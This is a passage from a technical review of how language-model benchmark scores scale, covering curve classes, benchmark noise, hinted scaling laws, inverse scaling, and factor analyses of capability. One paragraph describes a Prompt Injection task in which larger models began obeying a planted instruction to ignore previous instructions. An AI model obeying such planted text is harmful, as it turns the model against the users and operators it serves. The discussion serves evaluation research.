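For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss on held-out text, then sorted the plots into six classes. The examples in the table come from several studies, not only from the 46 tasks.

| Class | What performance does as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little variation around the trend | HellaSwag, in Gadre and colleagues' models |
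| Inverse | Falls | Hindsight Neglect, in models before GPT-4 |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA, in Gadre and colleagues' models |
| Noisy | Rises, with large variation around the trend | ARC-Challenge, in models with about a billion parameters |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), in small models with similar losses |
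| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Three-digit addition, in GPT-3 models |

The researchers sorted the plots by eye so that the result wouldn't depend on one formula, and they accept that others might disagree about particular tasks. The figure of 18 out of 46 also has a wide margin of error. It would be about 14 percentage points either way even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all benchmarks, which they aren't.

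The 39% is the share of tasks whose curves are easy to extrapolate. Models improve on a larger share, because scores also rise in the noisy and breakthrough classes. In the first version of the paper, Lourie and colleagues described the breakthrough tasks as ones that an S-curve fits better than the formula they took from Gadre and colleagues. In that formula, accuracy rises ever more steeply as loss falls. If its constant γ is 1 and the first drop of 0.5 nats adds 5 points, the next three drops of the same size add about 8, 14 and 22. If accuracy on a task instead starts at 25% and rises by 5, 25, 15 and 5 points over the same four drops, it never falls and the total gain is nearly the same, but the formula fits it badly. Such a task would be regular under Krajewski and colleagues' law, which produces S-curves.

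A score that follows an S-curve is hard to forecast when all the small models are on the flat part at the bottom, but it still counts as improving with scale.

### The same task in two setups

Lourie and colleagues then checked whether a task stays in its class when another laboratory runs the experiment. Their second set of models came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose pretraining text. The two sets of experiments shared ten tasks. Lourie and colleagues took 200 DataDecide checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on the C4 corpus to plot both sets on the same axis.

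Three of the ten tasks illustrate the differences. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models. MMLU rose in both, though with different shapes and amounts of noise. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models, fairly clearly because their losses covered too narrow a range. If a score rises by 10 points for each nat that the loss falls, and the models' losses span only 0.2 nats, the trend changes the score by only 2 points. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores for the same one-billion-parameter model, retrained with different random seeds, could have a standard deviation that large.

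The cause of the CommonsenseQA difference is harder to identify because the networks and several parts of the test differed at once. Gadre and colleagues' testing software offered fewer answer options, used different prompts, and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt from task to task. The comparison therefore shows that the task's class can change, but not why. The software's answer key for Social IQa also contained errors, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out. A bad enough key can produce inverse scaling by itself, since better models will match it less often.

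The choice of validation text also matters. In Lourie and colleagues' CoQA example, switching from web text to program code reversed the apparent order of two training corpora. The choice also affected the comparison on HellaSwag. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when the validation text was C4, but when it was code, the C4 models seemed much better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss.

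A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. Suppose a model trained on each corpus scores 60% on HellaSwag and has a loss of 2.8 on web text, but the C4 model has a loss of 2.4 on code and the RedPajama model 1.2. The two models share a point on a plot of HellaSwag score against web loss, but on a plot against code loss, the C4 model appears to reach 60% far sooner, at a much higher loss, because it is worse at code.

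### Signal and noise

Some of the curves may look irregular only because the benchmark measures performance badly. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to check this in *Signal and Noise*. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the mean. If 25 models average 36% and range from 30% to 42%, the signal is 0.33. If a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points over its last few checkpoints, the noise is 0.017, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

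A benchmark needs to separate different models' scores while keeping each model's score stable. HellaSwag has little noise, but small models score close together on it. ARC-Challenge separates models more, but a single 1-billion-parameter model's score varied over a range of 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints, when the model was hardly changing.

Heineman and colleagues compared each benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio with its decision accuracy, a measure from DataDecide. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of training corpora in which the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better large model, so guessing gives 50%. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal or noise alone correlated with it only weakly. The researchers also predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from those of smaller models. The errors tended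 to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's own score was noisier, with a correlation of 0.65.

One remedy is to replace the usual score with the task loss per byte of the correct answer. The table gives some of the results when models with 150 million parameters are used to predict how models with one billion parameters rank. The ratios in the table are for the larger models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, task loss | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, task loss |
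|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

With the usual scores, the small models were no better than a coin toss on GSM8K. Using task loss instead raised decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and lowered forecasting error on 73%. But on SQuAD, a reading test, it raised forecasting error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

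These gains may not carry over to accuracy, because Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for the small and the large models. The 77% for GSM8K is how often small models' task losses predict which large model will have the lower task loss. A developer who wants correct answers needs to know which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict this, scoring the small models by the probability they gave the correct answer and the large models by accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks it stayed near chance, and exceeded 80% only when they also changed the score used for the large models.

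Averaging over tasks doesn't reliably remove the problem either. When Heineman and colleagues forecast the average of six mathematics tasks, they were off by 46% using the usual scores and by 5% using task loss. Small models that fail at one kind of mathematics tend to fail at the others too, so the errors don't cancel.

Removing bad questions may help. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio. The top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full test, and using only those subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suspect that a low ratio indicates poor questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so this is only weak support.

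### Choosing training text without a curve

DataDecide also shows that a developer can sometimes make a good choice without an accurate forecast. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. They then tried to predict which corpus in each pair would give the better 1-billion-parameter model, measured by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

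The simplest method was to train one small model on each corpus and pick the corpus whose model scored higher. At 150 million parameters, this picked the right corpus in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute. Choosing a corpus requires only the order of two models, which can stay the same as they grow even when the curve is hard to describe. The simple method fails when the curves cross between the small size and the large one. Magnusson and colleagues report seeing this often, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

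The compute needed for useful decisions varied enormously between tests. ARC-Easy gave good decisions from models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while BoolQ gave useful ones only from checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter runs themselves. HellaSwag, Social IQa and WinoGrande were uninformative until compute reached a certain level, after which decisions steadily improved. A survey that used only models below that level would probably find no trend on these tests.

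Continuous scores helped most at small sizes. Scoring models by the probability they gave the correct answer led to the right decision more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two programming tests, using models with 0.01% of the target's compute. But as the small models approached the target's size, ordinary accuracy usually led to better decisions, and decisions based on the probability, which doesn't account for the wrong options, sometimes got worse.

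### Hints for tasks that small models fail

When small models score zero, there is no signal to improve. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the task easier. They give the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and measure accuracy as the hint grows. In a third version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. They then fit one formula to scale and hints together:

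accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. L and A here are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is the floor score that failing models get. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

The method treats hints as equivalent to extra compute. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, giving a model half the solution adds 4 inside the brackets, as much as two tenfold increases in compute. A small model's score with half the solution then predicts the unaided score of a model with a hundred times the compute.

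On GSM8K, models in an open series called Delphi stayed near zero until about 10²² operations of training compute. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Using the stronger-model version and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations to the fit hardly helped. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

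Researchers can therefore predict at least some breakthrough curves if they collect the right information below the jump. However, the method assumes a roughly constant exchange rate between hints and compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues found this assumption more reasonable for some models and types of hint than for others. The method also requires a worked solution or a model that can already do the task. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, a safety team would have to write the solutions itself.

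### How the more optimistic studies chose their tasks

Much of the disagreement about whether downstream scores scale smoothly comes from the choice of tasks. Gadre and colleagues based their accurate forecasts on 17 tasks on which at least one small model scored well above chance. Magnusson and colleagues chose ten tests that suited models with up to a billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues kept all 46 tasks, including those on which most of the models were guessing.

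The choice of cases can also make an older method look worse. In their main comparisons, van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases where every model in a family scored above zero without hints. The ordinary method's 21-point error therefore comes from cases chosen to be hard for it.

None of these choices is improper. A developer who wants benchmarks for steering a training run can pick ones whose scores rise steadily and ignore the rest. Someone who wants to know when models will be able to find a particular kind of security flaw can't choose their task that way, so the results from all 46 tasks are a better warning for them.

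### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The worst case for a forecaster is a score that falls as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, all of the lowest grade because none demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences to earn a higher one. The organisers checked each task on models from several developers, including private models that contestants couldn't use, and hired people to confirm that the answers were right. Since contestants were searching for failures, the contest can't show how common inverse scaling is.

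McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- **Strong prior.** The model prefers something it has memorised to what the prompt asks for. In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder".
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model copies mistakes that people make in its training text. Modus Tollens presents arguments such as "If John has a pet, he has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; so he doesn't have a pet" and asks whether the conclusion is correct. It is, but people often get this wrong, and so did larger models.
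- **Distractor task.** The model does an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA asks what a beagle is *not*, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, and larger models choose "dog".
- **Misleading examples.** The solved examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In Hindsight Neglect, every good bet in the examples wins and every bad bet loses. The model must then judge a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happened to win. On average the bet loses $46.70, but larger models called it a good decision.

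Modus Tollens is weaker evidence than it appears from its curve, because the correct answer to every question is "yes". A small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without using any logic. Most models scored close to either 100% or 0%, and the fall from one to the other may partly reflect a change in which word the models tend to output.

The distractor explanation matters most for interpreting scores, because it means a score can fall as a model becomes more capable. On 100 questions like the one about the beagle, a small model that understands nothing would get about 50 right by guessing. A medium model might recognise the dog but overlook the "not" on 80 questions and guess on the other 20, which would give it about 10 right. It would score lower than the small model even though it knows more about dogs. A large model that reads 90 questions properly and guesses on the rest would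 get about 95.

### How many of the falls reversed

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra, and still fell on the other four: Redefine, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and Prompt Injection.

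McKenzie and colleagues point out that on four of the six U-shaped tasks (Memo Trap, NeQA, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction), the largest PaLM models still did worse than the smallest, so a U-shape doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models recovered. There were only four PaLM sizes, so each upturn rests on one or two models. Wei and colleagues suggest that large models learn to ignore the distractor, but they call this speculative and didn't test it. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still gives much the same explanation for inverse scaling, that the wrong answers are more probable as text than the right ones.

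Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, scores on the four tasks where larger models had kept doing worse became flat or U-shaped as model size increased. When the example also showed its reasoning and the models wrote out their own, accuracy on Modus Tollens was nearly perfect at every size. The original decline therefore depended on the combination of model, task and prompt. GPT-4, which had reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, also did well on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown but did badly on Memo Trap, scoring below every GPT-3 model.

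Scores can also rise and then fall. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must copy or capitalise a sentence that contains an instruction, such as one to ignore previous instructions. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence. Scores rose with training compute up to about 10²¹ operations, then fell as models began to obey the planted instruction. Someone who had measured only the smaller models would have forecast steady progress against this kind of attack.

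### Single questions and longer reasoning

More recent work has found falling scores inside ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse. Their share ranges from 3.9% of the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% of BoolQ. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54%. The problems were selected because they showed a decline, so its size is less informative than it looks, and some problems may have qualified by chance. But a benchmark's average can evidently rise while larger models do worse on a minority of its questions.

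Scores can also fall as a single model reasons for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences about probabilities to questions such as "You have an apple and an orange; how many fruits do you have?", where the answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning got longer. Its reasoning included the simple answer but then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

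The researchers studied the length of reasoning in two ways. They told the model how much to reason, and separately they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it didn't fall when the researchers set the length. The second method can't separate cause from effect, because a confused model may write more. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when told to reason more, but without that instruction its longer answers were worse than its shorter ones.

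Gema and colleagues classified trends more strictly than Lourie and colleagues did, calling a trend inverse only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. By that standard, results differed between models even on the same task. Accuracy stayed high on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests however long the models reasoned, and it fell little on the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

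## Comparisons of released models: why a rising score is read as capability

Few groups can afford to train a frontier model at several sizes, so most claims about what scale improves rest on comparisons of models already released. These models differ in size, training text, post-training and much else, so comparing them is a poor experiment. But there are thousands of them, and a model that scores higher than others on one benchmark usually scores higher on the rest. Researchers summarise this pattern as a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that explains most of the differences between models' scores. When scores on a new benchmark follow that dimension, it is natural to conclude that the benchmark measures a capability.

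### Principal components and factors

Two statistical methods produce such a dimension. The table gives the scores of five imaginary models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Exam questions | Arithmetic | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 18 | 20 | 26.7 |
| B | 51 | 39 | 20 | 36.7 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 60 | 46.7 |
| D | 79 | 51 | 40 | 56.7 |
| E | 78 | 62 | 60 | 66.7 |

The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. Here it weights all three benchmarks equally, so a model's position on it amounts to the model's average score. This component accounts for 75% of the total variance (the squared distances of all the scores from their benchmark's mean). The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, compares programming with the other two benchmarks and accounts for another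 23%.

Suppose we rebuilt the table from only the first component. Model D is ten points above the overall average, so we would give it 70, 50 and 50, which is roughly right. Model C is exactly average, so we would give it 60, 40 and 40, but its programming score is as high as the best model's and its other scores are below average.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. With one factor, and with every benchmark rescaled to the same spread, it says that

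score = loading × factor + error

The error covers whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as its prompt format or mistakes in its answer key. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so three correlations are enough to calculate the loadings. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.80 between GSM8K and a test of mathematical knowledge. HellaSwag correlates with these two at 0.58 and 0.61, respectively. The squared loading of GSM8K is therefore 0.80 × 0.58 / 0.61 = 0.76, which means the factor explains 76% of the variance in GSM8K scores. It explains 84% for mathematical knowledge and 44% for HellaSwag, an average of 68%. Principal component analysis of the same correlations gives a first component that explains 78%. This method has no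 error term and counts some of the variance peculiar to each test as shared, so percentages from the two methods differ slightly in meaning.

Neither method says what its dimension is. The researcher looks at which benchmarks have the largest weights or loadings and picks a name.

### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, and kept 591 after removing near copies. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for human scores on different mental tests. They expected to find four separate abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, but that statistical model failed. Their final statistical model had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

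Their explanations for why the general factor is stronger in models than in people are mostly mundane. A test with hundreds of questions measures precisely, a model doesn't get tired halfway through, and the tests were rather alike, since nine of the 12 came from MMLU.

A large first component also adds less evidence than it seems to. If p benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

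(1 + (p − 1)r)/p

With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, one factor explains 75% of the variance. At the average correlation for humans, it would explain about half. The percentage mostly restates how high the average correlation is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance, across 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

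Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and instead found three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. They named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The language modelling factor consists largely of upstream metrics, since its main tasks measure how well a model predicts several bodies of text. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.53). GPT-NeoX had the highest language modelling score but slightly below-average reasoning, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was by far the best at reasoning but only moderately good at predicting text.

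Differences in training explain part of this apparent divergence between upstream and downstream metrics in released models. Instruction-tuned models tended to reason better and predict text worse, as expected from training that moves a model away from imitating ordinary text. EleutherAI also trained GPT-NeoX on the Pile, one of the test corpora. The sample was small, with only 29 models for 27 tasks. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 0.90 is the usual minimum. However, a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same grouping.

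Whether researchers find one factor or three depends partly on how they describe the data and on which tests they use. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate with one another, so someone could summarise the same data as one general factor plus some specialised ones. Ilić and Gignac couldn't have found a language modelling factor, because none of their tests measured text prediction.

### Forecasting other tasks from a few benchmarks

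Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that the shared dimension can also predict scores on tasks that were not used to derive it. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%.

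All eight benchmarks had positive weights in the first component, from 0.55 for GSM8K to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A ten-point gain on GSM8K therefore raises a model's general score about seven times as much as the same gain on TruthfulQA.

Within each family, the general score rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but at very different rates. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models and 0.13 for its older OPT models. Ruan and colleagues concluded that families share the same few underlying capabilities and differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them. If so, a single law can cover every family:

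accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on the first three components, and σ is the logistic function. The researchers fit the other constants separately for each new task. This observational scaling law requires no training, and it also works for models whose training compute is secret.

Ruan and colleagues first tested the law on four BIG-Bench tasks for which Wei and colleagues had reported emergence, fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. On two-digit multiplication, the typical error (root mean square) was about 10 points, compared with about 35 for a forecast from training compute. On three-digit subtraction, the fitted curve rises from 10% to 90% as compute grows about sixfold, measured as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. Plotting dozens of models reveals a steep slope that would look like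 a jump if the models were spaced a factor of ten apart in compute. Ruan and colleagues also registered their predictions in May 2024, and the curves held up well when they checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

They then predicted how models would do as agents, on tasks that take many rounds of action. On AgentBench, they held out GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the typical error was about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, they held out GPT-4 and missed its score by 6 points. Each test covered only one or two models, but the predictions came from ordinary benchmarks in which the model only answers questions or writes short programs. The programming benchmark HumanEval had the largest weight in both predictions.

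Epoch AI, a research group, has turned the shared dimension into a public ranking. Its Epoch Capabilities Index applies the test designers' S-curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness and each model a single capability score. The models don't all need to have been tested on the same benchmarks. If models that score 50% on a new benchmark score 95% on an old one, Epoch AI can rate the new one as much harder, and then compare a model tested only on the new benchmark with one tested only on the old. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra equals about four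 months of progress.

The index assumes that one number per model is enough. Truong and colleagues use the same kind of curve but claim only that an estimated ability carries over between benchmarks with the same measurement objective.

### The argument from a rising score to a capability

With these results in hand, the inference from a rising score to a capability can be set out properly:

1. Greater scale improves many abilities at once.
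2. Scores on this benchmark rise with scale, and models that score high on it also score high on other benchmarks.
3. So this benchmark probably draws on the same abilities as the others.

This argument is reasonable. Four-option history questions, word problems with written answers, and programming problems graded by running the code have little in common as tests, so if their scores rise together, a shared ability is a more plausible explanation than coincidence. The agent forecasts are even stronger evidence. If the common dimension reflected only skill at multiple-choice tests, it should not have helped predict whether GPT-4 could complete a long task.

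A rising score is weaker evidence of a capability if scores also often rise with scale on benchmarks that don't measure one. Suppose that 90% of capability benchmarks show a steady rise, and that before seeing the curve you thought a given benchmark was equally likely to measure a capability or something else. A steady rise then makes the odds nine to one in favour of a capability if 10% of the other benchmarks also rise steadily, but only three to two if 60% of them do.

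Nobody has measured that percentage, but a score can rise with scale, and with other scores, for several reasons even if it doesn't measure the ability its name suggests.

### Scale as a common cause

Suppose that larger models are better at mathematics and also write longer replies, that each of these correlates with scale at 0.8, and that neither affects the other. They will still correlate with each other at 0.64, so a benchmark that rewarded length would correlate with mathematics tests. That correlation would be real, but it wouldn't tell us what the benchmark measured.

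One check is whether scores on different tasks still correlate after removing the effect of model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran this check for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the most difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score predicted from each model's parameter count. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

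A difference in scores that parameter count doesn't explain needn't reflect a difference in ability. Parameter count is only one part of scale, and a model can also score higher because it was trained on more text, as Chinchilla did when it beat Gopher, a model four times larger. Developers who train on more text may also do more post-training and put more effort into popular benchmarks.

### Practice on the test

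Preparing a model for a benchmark can raise its score in ways that have little to do with the ability the benchmark is named after. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions, but on half of the questions it fails to connect what it knows with the letters A to D and picks one at random. It will score 47.5%. Once it learns the format, it can use everything it knows and guess the rest, so its score will rise by 22.5 points to 70% even though it has learned no new facts.

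Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks. They distinguish it from contamination, in which the model has seen the actual test questions. Training on the test task is not cheating, since developers may include question-and-answer text simply because their users ask questions, but it distorts comparisons between models. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models scored higher than older ones with the same pretraining compute. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks before testing it, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Some apparent cases of emergence also faded, because smaller models scored above chance after this training.

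Adjusting for practice makes sense when comparing models' underlying ability. Someone who intends to use a model exactly as released has less reason to adjust, since a model without that practice will get the answers wrong.

Factor analysis offers only partial protection. If practice raises the score on one benchmark, that benchmark's error term can absorb the gain. But if developers train models on multiple-choice questions in general, scores rise on many benchmarks at once and the gain becomes part of the general factor. Contamination can have the same effect, because a developer who collects more of the web will probably collect more leaked questions from every benchmark, and a larger model may remember more of them.

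### When direction is a poor guide

A capability benchmark's score doesn't have to rise steadily either, because the scoring rule can make it jump or fall while the loss on the right answers improves. If a steady rise were the criterion, CommonsenseQA would have measured a capability in the DataDecide models but not in Gadre and colleagues' models.

Tendencies can also rise steadily with model size. For example, three models of increasing size might give advice on 40, 55 and 70% of a set of medical questions and tell the user to see a doctor on the rest. An evaluator who calls the test "helpfulness" would report those percentages, which have a rank correlation of +1 with size. An evaluator who calls it "caution" would report the same behavior as 60, 45 and 30%, which gives a correlation of −1.

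Accuracy can also be reversed, by plotting the error rate instead, so being able to reverse a curve doesn't by itself distinguish a tendency from a capability. But an arithmetic test has right answers, and everyone agrees which direction is better before looking at any model. In the medical example, the evaluator's choice of direction is a judgement about how models should behave. The curve can't settle that judgement, or show whether the larger models advise more often because they know more medicine or because they are less careful.

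### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. Part of the evidence is whether tests of the same ability correlate with one another (convergent validity), and do so more strongly than with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, two mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other no better than with a history quiz. These correlations are evidence that the benchmarks measure something, but not that they measure mathematics.

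The argument from a rising score relies almost entirely on convergence. Ilić and Gignac's correlations show that discrimination can fail badly. They classified three of their tests as measures of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows how these tests correlate with one another and with a test of health knowledge.

| | MMLU quantitative reasoning | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Health knowledge |
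|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU quantitative reasoning | – | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | – | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| HellaSwag | 0.45 | 0.58 | – | 0.83 |

Each of the three reasoning tests correlates more strongly with health knowledge than with either of the other reasoning tests. The MMLU test has only 51 questions, and its measurement noise lowers all of its correlations, but that doesn't explain the result for the other two tests. The table gives no support for calling these three tests measures of one separate reasoning ability. A researcher who looked only at convergence might still be satisfied, because all the correlations are positive and fairly large.

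Names can mislead in the same way when a test was built for another purpose. Burnell and colleagues found that the two tasks with the highest loadings on the reasoning factor were TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias. They suggest that a model has to reason about the question to avoid the false or biased answer. That may be right, but it is an interpretation made after seeing the loadings.

Kearns's tasks distinguish somewhat better between different abilities. Scores on two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while scores on judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

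### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns thinks much of the apparent general ability is just model size. When he ran an ordinary factor analysis on his 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. He suspects that much of Ilić and Gignac's general factor is model size too.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has separate places for scale, capability and measurement error. In simplified form,

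capability = w × log(parameters) + the part that size doesn't explain

transformed score = loading × capability + error

There are five capabilities, each with its own w. The transformation allows for guessing and straightens the S-curve that benchmark scores usually follow, so a linear model can fit them. No factor dominates in this version, and the three largest explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They group the tasks fairly sensibly. One covers simple counting and parsing, another covers sarcasm and everyday causal reasoning, and a third covers tracking objects through many steps, which improves mainly in the largest models.

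This is a better description of how scores might arise, but it doesn't show that the general factor was an illusion. When Kearns straightened the scores without giving the model any information about size, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also still explains between 38 and 55% of the differences on each of the three largest new factors. The structured model's average error on the best scores of tasks left out of the fit was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

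Ilić and Gignac report a lower figure, with size explaining about 25% of the variance in their general factor. The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because they rest on different curves. Ilić and Gignac's basic correlation assumes a straight line between ability and the raw number of parameters, although they found that ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after that. Kearns fitted an S-curve to the logarithm of size, which suits that shape better. The choice of models also matters. The median model in Ilić and Gignac's sample had 7.2 billion parameters, and when many models are about the same size, size can't explain why some do better than others.

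On either figure, parameter count accounts for at most half of the general factor, so calling the factor a mere proxy for size is too strong. Even a much higher figure wouldn't settle what the factor is. If scale makes models more capable, a true measure of capability should correlate with size, but so would a measure of something irrelevant that also grows with size. It is hard to tell the two apart from a survey of released models.

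Experiments can establish more than comparisons of released models can. A researcher could hold a model's size constant, train it specifically in mathematics, and check whether its scores rise on new mathematics tests and stay the same on tests of other subjects. If a supposed mathematics benchmark rose just as much after practice with multiple-choice history questions, its name would be wrong. Kearns says his own model is observational and can't establish what causes the scores.

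### What a high score can hide

Even a valid test of an ability can mislead readers about what a model will do, because the usual score is an average over attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently current models do things that people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt that at least three of four people had solved and three close variants of it. One family asks for the colours of particular letters in a neon sign, and others involve counting objects, following an arrow or obeying a simple rule about wording.

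Each model answered each prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The strict score starts with the chance, for each prompt, that four answers drawn from the six are all correct. It is the product of these chances across the four prompts in the family. For example, a model that gets a prompt right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on it. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers avoid the mistake, so the chance that all four are correct is 33%.

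| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

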